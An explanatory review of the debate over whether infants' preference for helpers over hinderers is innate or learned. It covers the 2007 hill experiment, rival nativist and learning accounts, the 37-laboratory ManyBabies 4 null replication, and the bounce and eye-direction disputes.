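# Is early social evaluation innate or learned? The moral core and its rivals

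## What the two kinds of account claim and what each predicts

Social evaluation is liking or disliking an individual because of how it acted towards others. For most of the twentieth century, developmental psychologists thought children acquired it from teaching, their own reasoning and life among other people. Since 2007, experiments with infants too young to talk have led some researchers to conclude that part of it is innate. Others doubt the findings, or accept them but attribute them to what infants learn in their first months.

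Much of the argument concerns one short puppet scene, the hill task. A wooden shape with googly eyes, the protagonist, tries to climb a hill and fails. In some showings another shape, the helper, pushes the protagonist to the top. In others a shape of a different colour, the hinderer, pushes it down. Adults find the helper nicer. *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core* (Woo, Tan and Hamlin, 2022) reports that infants of six and ten months reached for the helper more often than the hinderer, though several laboratories have since failed to find this preference.

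If the preference is real, it still has to be explained. No one has taught these infants that helping is good, and neither shape has done anything for them. But other people have fed, lifted and comforted each of them many hundreds of times, and have probably taken things away from them a few times, so they could have learned the preference from being helped and hindered themselves.

### Three measures

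Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers infer what they like or expect from where they reach and look. In a manual choice test, an experimenter who does not know how each character behaved places both within reach and records which one the infant touches first. Each infant makes one choice, so researchers compare the proportion of infants who choose a given character with the 50 percent expected if infants had no preference.

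Hamlin (2013) reports in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that infants begin reaching at about four and a half months. For younger infants, researchers use preferential looking, in which they show the two characters together, time how long the infant looks at each, and count longer looking as liking.

Violation of expectation also relies on looking time, but here researchers take longer looking at an event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. After the hill scene, for example, ten-month-olds look longer when the climber approaches the hinderer than when it approaches the helper. Woo and colleagues take this to mean that the infants expected the climber to prefer the helper, which is separate from whom the infants themselves like. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, note that such studies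 need control conditions, because familiarity or symmetry may also make infants look longer.

Looking and reaching do not always show the same preference. In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants*, Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues (2013) showed infants one shape attacking another and then tested them with the pair. On average, the infants looked at the victim for 8.2 seconds and at the aggressor for 8.3, which indicates no preference, yet 16 of the 20 reached for the victim. If infants had no preference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 85 experiments. A null result on one measure therefore does not rule out a preference on another, and a three-month-old's looking may not reflect the same thing as a six-month-old's reaching.

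### Three nativist positions

Nativists hold that infants start out with some of the capacity for social evaluation, but they disagree about how much. Woo and colleagues propose a moral core of primitive abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant acts, and they argue that these abilities do not depend wholly on socialisation and learning. On their view, teaching and reflection extend the core, whereas older theories held that they build a moral sense from scratch.

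In an earlier statement, Hamlin tied the idea to cooperation, arguing that a group that lives by cooperating needs members who care about others and will make some sacrifice to help them. Its members must also be able to spot and dislike those who do not cooperate, and be willing to punish them or support their punishment. The hill task bears on the ability to spot and dislike them. Hamlin called the core innate in 2013, but by 2022 the preferred word was "early-emerging". The newer claim is harder to refute, because evidence that learning contributes something no longer counts against it.

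Renée Baillargeon and other developmental psychologists propose a more detailed account, in which innate principles of harm avoidance, fairness, group loyalty and authority constrain how infants reason about people's actions. These principles give infants expectations about particular events. If someone divides four crackers between two recipients, infants who apply the fairness principle should expect each to get two, and fifteen-month-olds do look longer at a split of three and one. When there isn't enough for everyone, group loyalty can override fairness, and toddlers then expect the distributor to favour its own group.

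Surian and colleagues, who are sympathetic to this view, add that moral principles such as fairness differ from the principles infants apply to objects or numbers because they concern what ought to happen as well as what will happen. Looking times cannot easily show whether infants have a sense of what ought to happen, because an infant would look longer at the unequal split whether it found the split wrong or merely unusual.

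Both proposals follow a model from Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who endorses neither. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she argues for six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each works from birth, automatically and without awareness, and represents abstract properties that the senses do not detect directly. The system for agents covers causal powers, goals and the efficiency of actions, and the system for social beings covers creatures that share experiences and form lasting relationships.

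Spelke does not include morality among the core systems. Two of the systems concern people, one for agents and one for social beings, but helping fits inside neither, because recognizing help requires seeing one individual take up another's goal. Spelke holds that the core systems do not at first share information, and that children combine them later with the aid of language. She is therefore fully nativist about agents and social beings, but she explains the hill results by simpler social cues, such as one character copying another, rather than by a moral capacity.

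Surian and colleagues object that infants seem to represent agents more richly than this. In one study, infants who had seen an agent help expected it to share fairly, while those who had seen it hinder did not. If that result is solid, goals and efficiency alone can't easily explain it. They also cite an opposing view from Susan Carey, another defender of core knowledge, who includes justice, along with electrons, among the things that evolution gave humans no built-in device for detecting.

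### Four ways infants might learn it

The simplest learning account is association, which Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* to explain the hill results. An infant sees one character with something pleasant and another with something unpleasant, and comes to feel the same way about each character as about the thing it appeared with. The infant need not notice that the climber wants anything. On this account, a coloured lamp that lit up whenever a pleasant sound played would become attractive in the same way.

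Woo and colleagues raise a richer account as a rival to their own view, one that draws on infants' own experience. A six-month-old cannot crawl, but it has presumably tried to get hold of things and failed, been helped on some of these occasions and obstructed on others, and felt pleased or frustrated accordingly. It may also have watched the same happen to other people. It could then extend those feelings to strangers. On this account, the infant does understand the climber's predicament and has learned how to feel about the two characters who intervene.

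Another account, *Connecting the Dots on the Origins of Social Knowledge* (Tasimi, 2020), proposes that infants rapidly build social knowledge as they pursue relationships with their caregivers. Most infants in the populations psychologists have studied get warm and fairly prompt responses. On this account, they come to see such treatment as normal and are put off by a character who hinders someone in difficulty.

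Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, also stress everyday interaction, but as constructivists they reject both labels, "innate" and "learned". They argue that children form moral concepts by interpreting and evaluating what happens between people, and sometimes reject what their community tells them, which a child who only absorbed local norms could not do. Because they posit no built-in moral capacity, they belong with the learning accounts on the hill task, though they would dislike that classification.

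The account in *The ABC of moral development* (Govrin, 2014) is harder to classify as innate or learned. Govrin holds that infants learn the rules of right and wrong through early interactions with a caregiver, and that without care they would not learn them, just as a child who never hears speech does not learn to talk. But Govrin also thinks that nearly all moral judgements share a universal and innate deep structure, in which an observer considers two parties, and that the relationship between infant and caregiver affects this structure. Govrin concedes that there is no direct evidence of how infants learn moral principles, so for now the account is a proposal about what researchers should look for.

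The remaining account is cultural learning. It depends on a distinction that Heyes (2019) draws in *Is morality a gadget?* between learning *about* other people and learning *from* them. Children learn about others when they become good at recognising faces by looking at them, whether or not the people they look at are good at it too. Learning to read aloud requires learning from others, because the skill has to pass to the child from someone who can already read.

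An infant in the hill task may have learned about others, by noticing that people cheer up when someone helps them, or learned from a parent, by picking up the parent's approval of helping from a smile or a change of voice. The parent need not intend this; Heyes writes of norms that "leak" out of people in their emotional reactions. Only the second kind of learning would let a moral outlook pass down the generations and improve by cultural selection. Heyes says she tried to find out whether morality arises this way and could not, partly because researchers have paid too little attention to what children have the chance to learn in everyday life.

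### What a learner needs to start with

All of these learning accounts assume that the infant starts with some preferences or abilities. Learning by association requires events that the infant already finds pleasant or unpleasant. An infant that generalises from its own frustrations must already treat the climber as something that can have a goal and fail to reach it. In Tasimi's account, the infant starts with an interest in faces and voices and an ability to pick up regularities. Heyes grants that general-purpose learning may start from strong inherited priors, which are what a learner assumes or favours before it has seen any data.

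Nativists also allow for learning. Hamlin expects the moral core to combine with experience to produce the morality of a particular culture. *Moral Babies?* (2025), a handbook chapter that finds the evidence for early moral distinctions compelling, leaves open how far the earliest learning guides infants' preferences. The two sides still disagree about whether infants start with anything that concerns how one individual treats another, or whether a preference for some events over others, an interest in people and a good general ability to learn are enough to explain early social evaluation.

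### What "innate" means, and what might be innate

In this dispute, a capacity is innate if the individual does not acquire it through learning. It may still appear some time after birth and may need a normal environment to develop.

Spelke describes a classic case, Eleanor Gibson's work on depth perception. Gibson and her colleagues reared rats and cats in the dark, then placed them on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other, both covered by a sheet of glass. The rats avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light. The cats at first walked on both sides, then started to avoid the deep one over the following days as their vision improved. The cats needed light for their vision to develop, but they could not have learned to avoid the drop from experience, because in their experience both sides were safe.

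No one can raise infants without social experience to test whether social evaluation is innate. Hamlin's definition of an innate moral core requires it to emerge without particular experiences, such as being helped or harmed, seeing others helped or harmed, or being explicitly taught. Dahl and Killen reply that almost any social contact is a morally relevant experience, and that an infant with no such experience would not survive to be studied. They conclude that psychologists should stop asking whether morality is innate.

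They are right about the experiment, but their conclusion seems too strong. Heyes agrees that genes and environment contribute to every trait, but asks whether the *information* in a trait comes from natural selection, the individual's own experience, or other people. We can ask this about infants' preference for helpers without assuming that any infant grows up without being helped. The information may have more than one source.

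The question also has to say what is supposed to be innate. There are at least three candidates, and an infant could have one without the next:

- **Detecting helping.** The infant recognises that one individual is furthering another's goal.
- **Liking helpers.** The infant is drawn to those who help, or put off by those who hinder.
- **Judging helping to be right.** The infant holds that the helper acted as one should, or that the hinderer did something wrong.

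Detecting does not entail liking, and liking does not entail judging. A bully is often quick to see what another child wants, and uses the knowledge to get in the way. Dahl and Killen point out that infants also prefer puppets who share their taste in food, which is not a moral judgement, and that choosing one puppet over another does not show that the infant thinks badly of the other. In their view, children make categorical judgements of right and wrong, out of concern for welfare and rights, at three or four years of age. Surian and colleagues accept that a preference need not involve a sense of obligation, and that obligation is very hard to test in infants. But they see initial support for a sense of obligation in how infants connect fair and unfair behaviour with praise, blame and reward.

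The nativist positions therefore differ in how much they claim is innate. Spelke's systems supply ingredients for detecting help. The moral core covers both detecting help and liking the helper. Innate principles about how people ought to act would cover judgement as well. An infant's reach for the helper is primarily evidence about liking. It is evidence about detecting help only if the infant reached because the character had helped, and it shows very little about judgement.

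### Five tests

Since nobody can withhold help from infants, researchers have to separate the accounts by less direct means.

| Test | If the evaluation is innate | If infants learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of onset | It can appear before infants have had much relevant experience | It appears only after the experience that teaches it |
| Changed experience | Experience adjusts the preference but does not create it | Different experience produces a different preference |
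| Generality across scenes | Infants favour helpers wherever they understand the goal | Infants favour helpers where the scene resembles what they know, or where something pleasant accompanies the helper |
| Individual differences that follow care | Quality of care makes little difference | Infants with responsive caregivers favour helpers more |
| Learnability | A learner with no built-in evaluation cannot get it from an infant's input | Such a learner can |

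The debate has so far relied mostly on age of onset. Woo and colleagues reason that three-month-olds have had less opportunity to learn than six-month-olds, so a preference at three months is stronger evidence for a core. How much stronger depends on how fast infants learn, and Heyes regards inferring "innate" from "early" as a bias of the whole field. A late onset would not refute nativism either, as Gibson's cats show. Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, find no clear evidence of a moral core in any of the standard tasks. They date the first moral insight to between 18 and 24 months, when children come to recognise themselves and to see that other people have feelings distinct from their own. On their account, a six-month-old's response to the hill scene is not yet moral understanding.

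The closest test to rearing in the dark is to change what infants experience. The learning accounts differ over how long such a change must last to reverse a preference. If the preference comes from association alone, a few minutes of new pairings in the laboratory should be enough, but if it rests on months of care, reversing it should take a lasting change in how the caregiver behaves. Heyes cites an experiment in which adults saw a smile while grimacing themselves, or a grimace while smiling. After only 16 such occasions, they became more likely to answer smiles with grimaces and grimaces with smiles. But a reversal of this kind does not prove that the original response was learned, because training can also override an innate one. Finding infants whose ordinary lives had given them a different preference to begin with would be stronger evidence of learning.

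The accounts also make different predictions about how widely infants' preferences generalise. Researchers have built other scenes in which the protagonist drops a ball or struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and have run versions in which a mechanical claw takes the protagonist's place. The moral core predicts that infants will prefer the helper in each scene, but will have no preference when the same movements serve a claw, which has no goals. Association predicts that the preference will follow the pleasant event, whether or not a claw is used. If infants generalise from their own experience, they should do best in familiar situations, and a six-month-old knows more about dropped toys than about hills. Innate principles should extend further, to harm and fairness. Woo and colleagues report uneven evidence for this. Infants prefer helpers at three to six months, but most of the evidence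 that they prefer *fair* individuals comes from the second year. By contrast, young infants seem to expect fair sharing but not helping. A nativist can say, as Woo and colleagues do, that the parts of the core are built differently, but the idea of a moral core did not predict this pattern.

On Tasimi's account, infants who have had less responsive care should show a weaker preference for helpers, or none, so individual differences are a natural test of it. The moral core account allows some variation between infants but gives no reason to expect it to correlate with care. Even a clear correlation would not be enough to show that care shapes the preference, because parents also pass on genes, and a placid, sociable baby may receive warmer care than a difficult one would from the same parent. Studies that change how parents respond and then measure whether the infant's preference changes avoid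 most of this problem.

The last test can be run without infants. Researchers give a learner, such as a computer program, the kind of input that an infant gets but no built-in evaluation of helping, and see whether it comes to favour helpers. Failure would support nativism only if the learner were otherwise as capable as an infant and its input as rich. Success would refute the argument that infants *could not* have learned the preference, but it would not show that they did. According to Heyes, models and laboratory experiments show how morality could be learned, but only observation of children's daily lives can show how it is learned. A fair test would therefore need a record of how often infants of three or six months see one person help another, and of what they see happen next.

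## The hill experiment and its 37-laboratory replication

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, psychologists at Yale University, reported the preference for helpers in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Their main experiment tested 28 infants, twelve aged six months and sixteen aged ten months. *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (2010), by the same team, used the same show with younger infants and described the show in more detail.

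Each infant sat facing a small stage with a green hill on it. When the curtain rose, the climber, a red wooden circle with googly eyes, was at the bottom. It moved up to a ledge, wiggled there for two seconds, then tried twice to get up the steep slope above and slid back each time. On its third try, either the helper came up from below and bumped it to the top, or the hinderer came down and bumped it to the bottom. The helper or hinderer then left the stage. The helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so that a preference for one shape or colour would not be mistaken for a preference for helpers.

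The researchers alternated the two endings until the infant habituated, meaning it had largely lost interest. After each ending, they timed how long the infant kept looking. They stopped when its total looking time over three showings in a row fell below half the total for the first three, or after 14 showings. Infants who take longer to work out which character does what therefore tend to see more showings.

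When then offered the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If infants had no preference, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments for the younger group and once in 240 for the older.

Infants might choose the helper over the hinderer because they like helpers, because they dislike hinderers, or both. To find out, the researchers added a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. Nearly all the infants chose the helper over the neutral character, and nearly all chose the neutral character over the hinderer, which suggests that infants both like helpers and dislike hinderers.

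The researchers also used a control condition to test whether infants simply like things that push upwards. They replaced the climber with an inanimate object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, and infants showed no preference between the character that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. This is good evidence that the climber mattered, but it doesn't show which of its features were responsible. The object made no failed attempts and did not wiggle, so the two conditions differed in how things moved as well as in whether there was anyone to help. Scarf and colleagues later based a rival explanation on one such movement, the climber's bounce at the top.

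### Why the authors called the preference unlearned

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the capacity to evaluate individuals by their social interactions is "universal and unlearned", a phrase that HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quoted at the time. Their evidence included the infants' age and the lack of a difference between six- and ten-month-olds, although the older infants had had four more months to learn. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because every six-month-old chose the helper, so the older group could not have done better.

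The authors put most weight on the infants' position as onlookers. Neither character had done anything to the infants, who had never seen either of them before. The authors describe the infant as an "unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party", in a passage quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman in *Scientific American*. The infants therefore cannot have learned from their own dealings with the blue square that it is nice, but they may have learned from dealings with their parents that helping is nice.

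The remaining argument was that natural selection could have produced the ability, because all social animals benefit from distinguishing those who may help them from those who may harm them. But a useful ability can also be learned, and a few dozen infants in Connecticut were limited evidence for calling this one "universal".

### Three-month-olds, balls and boxes

If the preference comes from experience, younger infants should show less of it. The 2010 study therefore tested three-month-olds using preferential looking, with twelve infants in each comparison.

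| Pair shown after the hill scene | Mean looking time | Infants who looked longer at the first of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Helper and hinderer | 13.1 s and 6.2 s | 10 of 12 |
| Upward and downward pusher of an inanimate circle | 7.9 s and 10.9 s | 5 of 12 |
| Neutral character and hinderer | 12.3 s and 2.9 s | 10 of 12 |
| Helper and neutral character | 8.2 s and 8.6 s | 6 of 12 |

The infants looked away from the hinderer but were not drawn to the helper. Hamlin and colleagues call this a negativity bias, a tendency to give bad behaviour more weight than good. The bias is well established in adults, and it could have evolved because failing to spot an enemy usually does more harm than failing to spot a friend. Tasimi's account would also predict roughly this pattern, since an infant who takes kind treatment as normal should find hindering more remarkable than helping.

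With groups this small, the results are suggestive at best. If infants chose at random, a split of at least ten to two, in either direction, would occur in about one in 26 experiments. The number of infants who favoured the nicer character did not differ significantly between the last two rows, although the difference in looking times was statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether longer looking means liking at this age. To check, the researchers reviewed the 2007 videotapes of eleven six-month-olds and found that ten had looked longer at the helper before reaching for it. But all eleven had reached for the helper, so the tapes could not show whether an infant who preferred the hinderer would have looked longer at it. Infants also tend to look at what they are about to grab.

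In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn replaced the hill with other scenes. In the ball scene, a puppet drops the ball it is playing with, and another puppet either gives it back or takes it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that gave it back, and three-month-olds looked at it longer. In the box scene, the protagonist cannot get at a toy, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried to reproduce the box scene result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. They followed the published method as closely as they could in one attempt and changed it slightly in another, and found no preference in either.

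These scenes mattered to the nativist case because they have little in common on the surface. An infant who favours the helper on the hill, with the ball and at the box seems to be responding to the act of helping.

### Mixed results before 2025

Other laboratories also had trouble replicating the result. The most instructive failure is Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone's *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), which Hamlin helped to design. The team used animated hill videos made by Brandon Woo and Hamlin. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions, changed the procedure on her advice, and began the main experiment only after she confirmed it was close enough to the original. The journal agreed to publish the study before seeing the results. Half of the infants, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

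Woo and Hamlin, using the same videos in their own laboratory, had found that 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. Combined, the two samples give 39 of 64, or 61 percent. That is close to the result of Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian's meta-analysis of 26 studies, in which 68 percent of infants chose the prosocial character, or 64 percent after adjustment for publication bias, the tendency of negative results to go unpublished. As Schlingloff and colleagues report, the meta-analysis also found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in studies by independent laboratories. The difference could come from Hamlin and her collaborators' practice at running a delicate procedure, or from some influence on the infants that they haven't noticed.

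By 2020, a reasonable reader might have believed that infants have a real but modest preference for helpers. But a modest preference would not easily explain the 2007 result. If 64 percent of infants prefer helpers, at least 26 infants in a sample of 28 would choose the helper in only about one in 2,000 experiments. Either something about the original setting made the preference much stronger, or something other than a preference for helpers contributed to the result.

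### ManyBabies 4

One laboratory can rarely test more than a few dozen infants. ManyBabies, a consortium of developmental psychologists, therefore has many laboratories run the same experiment. Its fourth project repeated the hill task, with Hamlin as senior author. Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the study in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They registered their plan in advance, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, in the analysis. Some infants saw the climber helped and hindered, and the rest saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object. All watched a video instead of live puppets, and then chose by reaching.

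In the social condition, 49.34 percent of infants chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, 55.85 percent chose the character that had pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 percent or from the other. If anything, infants leaned towards the upward pusher more when there was no one to help, which is the reverse of the 2007 pattern.

If the laboratories divided the infants about evenly between the conditions, the margin of error on the figure for the social condition is roughly plus or minus six percentage points. A true rate of 55 percent is barely compatible with the data, and reliably detecting a preference that weak would take about 800 infants in that condition alone. A rate of 64 percent is not compatible, nor is anything near the 93 percent found in 2007. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, is absent, or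 develops later.

Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, notes that infants showed no preference for the helper across the ages tested. Differences between laboratories are harder to interpret, because each laboratory contributed only about fifteen usable infants on average, split between two conditions. With 37 sites, it is unlikely that one clumsy experimenter or one unusual population produced the null result. However, all the sites used the same video, so a fault in it could still explain the result.

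The laboratories excluded 44 percent of the infants they tested, a high proportion but not out of line for this kind of work. Schlingloff and colleagues excluded 37 percent, and the first experiment with three-month-olds lost 40 percent, half of them to fussiness and half to errors in procedure. The exclusions are also unlikely to have hidden a preference as large as earlier studies had suggested. About 82 percent of the excluded infants would have had to favour the helper for the rate among all the infants tested to be 64 percent.

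When the two conditions are coded correctly, habituation has no reliable effect on infants' choices across both conditions combined. The published paper had originally reported that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the helper or upward pusher than infants who did not (53.29 versus 49.21 percent). This seemed to support the defenders, because it suggested that a preference might appear among infants who had taken in the events properly. A few months later, Lucca and colleagues (2025) explained in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* that their coding of the conditions had misled them, and that the statistical effect they had reported applied only to the nonsocial condition, where there was nobody to help.

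The corrected figure is an average over both conditions and is much smaller than the effect in the nonsocial condition, so habituated infants in the social condition chose the helper slightly less often than the others, if they differed at all. The evidence that habituation makes no difference is weak, since the data are only 1.73 times as likely if it has no effect as if it has one. But the correction did not change the main result, and nothing in it supports the idea that the infants who paid proper attention preferred the helper.

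### The defenders' replies

The switch from a live puppet show to video is the most obvious possible explanation for the null result. Infants may follow a live show better than a screen, and may fail to connect the object in front of them with the character they saw on video. Reinecke raises this possibility, and quotes Michael Frank, the founder of ManyBabies, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong.

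The video may have mattered, but a fair amount of evidence suggests it wasn't the whole explanation. Margoni and Surian's meta-analysis found no difference between live and recorded shows. Woo and Hamlin got their 23 of 32 with videos, and the best new evidence for the preference also comes from videos.

That evidence is in Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. The researchers showed eleven-month-olds recorded puppet shows of the ball scene at home over Zoom and measured preferential looking. In the first of three experiments, one puppet always returned the ball and another always took it away, and the infants looked longer at the one that returned it. The researchers had registered this test in advance. No experimenter held up the puppets, which removed a possible source of bias.

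However, it is not a replication of the hill experiment. It differs from ManyBabies 4 in scene, measure and age, and any of these differences could account for the different outcome. There is some independent support for scene as the explanation, because the meta-analysis found larger effects for the ball than for the box.

In the other two experiments, a single inconsistent act was enough to upset the preference. Each puppet behaved the same way four times, and one of them also did the opposite once. When the odd act came last, the infants favoured the nicer puppet in only one of the planned analyses. They did not seem surprised by the change, so they may have missed it. When the odd act came first, they showed no preference. People are inconsistent at times, so an ability that works only for characters who never vary would be of limited use to an infant choosing whom to trust, whether it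 evolved for that purpose or the infant learned it in daily life.

Woo and colleagues acknowledge the failures, including the 37-laboratory one, but also argue more broadly that the overall preference is robust because it has appeared with people, puppets and animated shapes, in scenes of helping, comforting, protecting and sharing, and on several measures. A quirk of the hill scene could not explain all of these results. This is a serious point, but publication bias can affect studies of every kind of scene. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses as support. The main one, by Margoni and Surian, was in print by 2020, so it cannot have included the ManyBabies infants, who outnumber those in any of the small studies many times over.

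### What the null result does to each account

The replication weakens the moral-core view more than its rivals. The 2007 argument inferred an innate preference from an early one, and the largest study of infants at the relevant age did not find that early preference. Supporters can still cite experiments with other scenes and studies of what infants expect. But the hill task was the best-known evidence and has now had the most demanding test. Many of the other findings come from samples of a few dozen or fewer, and some come from the same laboratory, so it seems reasonable to trust them somewhat less than before.

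The null result does not support learning accounts either, because most of them set out to explain the same preference and several predicted it. A ten-month-old has had help with thousands of things. If infants generalise from such experience to strangers, they should have favoured the helper in ManyBabies 4. On Tasimi's account, infants with responsive caregivers should have done so too. A defender of learning can answer that the ball scene works better because dropped toys are more familiar to infants than hills. That is plausible, but it explains away the null result, just as blaming the video does. The result is less of a problem for association, which predicts a preference only where something pleasant happens alongside the helper.

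The replication hardly affects Spelke's position, because infants could have innate knowledge of agents and social beings without caring who helps whom. Baillargeon bases her proposed innate principles mainly on what infants expect people to do, which a reaching task does not measure. Ruffman and Kong, who place the first moral insight between 18 and 24 months, would expect younger infants to fail the task, as would Dahl and Killen if it required moral judgement.

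If the preference is real but appears only towards the end of the first year or later, that would fit learning, because older infants have had more experience, but it would fit maturation equally well, as with Gibson's cats. To separate the two, researchers would have to find out whether the preference appears earlier in infants who have had more of the relevant experience. A late onset would also need better evidence than the hill task has provided so far. Hamlin described the moral core in 2013 as essentially intact throughout life, yet Schlingloff and colleagues found no preference at fifteen months, and they cite a study by Cowell and Decety that found none between 12 and 24 months.

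The infants may still have had the capacity even though the task failed to reveal it. A reach depends on many things besides who helped whom. In Schlingloff and colleagues' study, 20 of the 32 infants chose the yellow triangle, whichever role it had played. But the ManyBabies task would have to be very insensitive to miss the capacity. Suppose that every infant who recognized the difference between the characters chose the helper, and the others picked at random. A true helper-choice rate of 55 percent, about the highest the data allow, would then mean that only one infant in ten had recognized the difference.

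That could happen if most of the infants did not understand that the climber was trying to reach the top, or if they recognized the help but did not care about it. The infants' choice between the characters cannot distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by also testing what the same infants expect the climber to do next. Infants who look longer when the climber approaches the hinderer, but who reach for either character at random, would have understood the scene without forming a preference.

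## Could infants simply learn which character goes with good events?

The association account proposes that infants could prefer the helper simply because they link it with something pleasant, without understanding the scene. If this explains the hill results, infants should choose whichever character an experimenter pairs with the pleasant event.

### The bounce

Scarf and colleagues noticed two potentially important events in the videos that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom released with their 2007 paper. Both the helper and the hinderer collide with the climber, which infants might dislike. The climber also bounces up and down when it reaches the top, which infants might enjoy. Infants therefore see the helper with both a collision and a bounce, but the hinderer with only a collision.

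If the bounce outweighs the collision, infants should choose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, as they did in the 2007 study. They should have no preference in the control condition, because the inanimate object never moved by itself and so never bounced. Scarf and colleagues suggest that three-month-olds may find the bounce less appealing. If it only just offsets the collision for them, they should avoid the hinderer without being drawn to the helper. Hamlin and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a negativity bias.

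Scarf and colleagues tested the idea on ten-month-olds with live puppet shows. Eight infants saw a helper push the climber to the top, where it stayed still. They also saw a neutral character travel the same route past a motionless climber. Seven of the eight then reached for the neutral character. Another 48 infants, in three groups of 16, saw a helper and a hinderer. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly.

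These groups are small. In a single group, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one in 13 experiments. The difference between the first two groups is better evidence, because one that large would occur by chance in only about one in 80.

Scarf and colleagues reason that moving the bounce should make no difference to an infant who evaluates helping, because the helper still gets the climber to the top. But that doesn't quite follow. An adult who saw someone tumble down a hill and then jump for joy would conclude that they had wanted to go down, or at least didn't mind. If infants read the bounce as happiness, the hinderer in that condition helped the climber. A cleaner test would use a pleasant event unconnected with the climber, such as a tune that plays whenever the hinderer appears.

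The experiment with eight infants is ambiguous too, because Scarf and colleagues had no separate evidence that infants dislike collisions. An infant who didn't realise that the climber wanted to go up might still have avoided the other character for shoving it. That would also be social evaluation, but of the shove itself rather than of hindering the climber.

### The climber's eyes

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, argues that the infants who watched Scarf and colleagues' shows may not have known what the climber wanted. In the 2007 show, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it always looked uphill. Scarf and colleagues left the pupils loose, and gravity made the climber look downhill much of the time. Their climber also moved at the same fast pace throughout, whereas the original slowed down as it struggled up and sped up as it slid back. Scarf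 and colleagues' climber kept climbing by itself between the helper's bumps, and it started down before the hinderer touched it.

Hamlin showed videos to 98 infants aged 6 to 11 months. Some saw the 2007 show, some saw the one Scarf and colleagues had made at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and the rest saw one of two new versions. In one new version, the climber looked uphill but never bounced. In the other, it bounced at the top but its eyes were loose.

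| Laboratory and show | Climber's eyes | When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otago, live | Loose | After help | 12 of 16 |
| Otago, live | Loose | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| Otago, live | Loose | After both | 8 of 16 |
| British Columbia, video of the Otago show | Loose | After help | 9 of 24 |
| British Columbia, new video | Loose | After help | 12 of 25 |
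| British Columbia, 2007 video | Fixed uphill | After help | 20 of 24 |
| British Columbia, new video | Fixed uphill | Never | 19 of 25 |

In Hamlin's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced. The hardest result for Scarf and colleagues to explain is the preference for the helper when the climber looked uphill but didn't bounce. Each character was then associated only with a collision, so on their account infants should have chosen at random.

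But Hamlin's results don't explain the Otago ones. She suggests that infants who could not tell what the climber wanted chose based on the bounce instead. If so, the 49 infants in her own laboratory who saw a loose-eyed climber bounce at the top should have favoured the helper, but only 21 of them chose it. After the same show, 75 percent of infants chose the helper in Otago and 38 percent in British Columbia. One possible reason for the difference is the change from a live show to video, and another is colour. Hamlin had only one set of the Otago videos, in which the hinderer was always yellow, and the infants Schlingloff and colleagues tested had favoured a yellow triangle whichever role it played.

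Hamlin also left out the most informative condition, in which the climber looks uphill throughout and bounces only after the hinderer has pushed it down. If infants still chose the helper, the bounce could hardly explain their choice. Testing this would take a far larger sample than either team used. Both studies had at most 25 infants per group, and both built on a preference for the helper that 37 laboratories later failed to find.

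### Help without a happy ending

Another way to test the account is to remove the pleasant event. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, did this with a bear, two rabbits and two boxes, each containing a different toy. The bear tried and failed to open one of the boxes. Each rabbit in turn helped it lift the lid, and the bear took hold of the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. One rabbit opened the box the bear had struggled with, and the other opened the box that now held the toy it had reached for. The show stopped there, so infants did not then see the bear react or take anything.

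Fifteen-month-olds favoured the rabbit that had made the toy available, while eight-month-olds favoured the one that had opened the original box. Woo and Spelke link the difference to what each age group understands, because younger infants tend to see opening the box as the bear's goal rather than as a step towards the toy.

Both rabbits made the same movement and nothing pleasant followed either, so an association with a pleasant outcome cannot explain these choices. A different association might explain the older group's choices: the toy became attractive when the bear grasped it, and some of that attraction passed to the rabbit that uncovered it. But this doesn't explain why the younger infants based their choices on the box.

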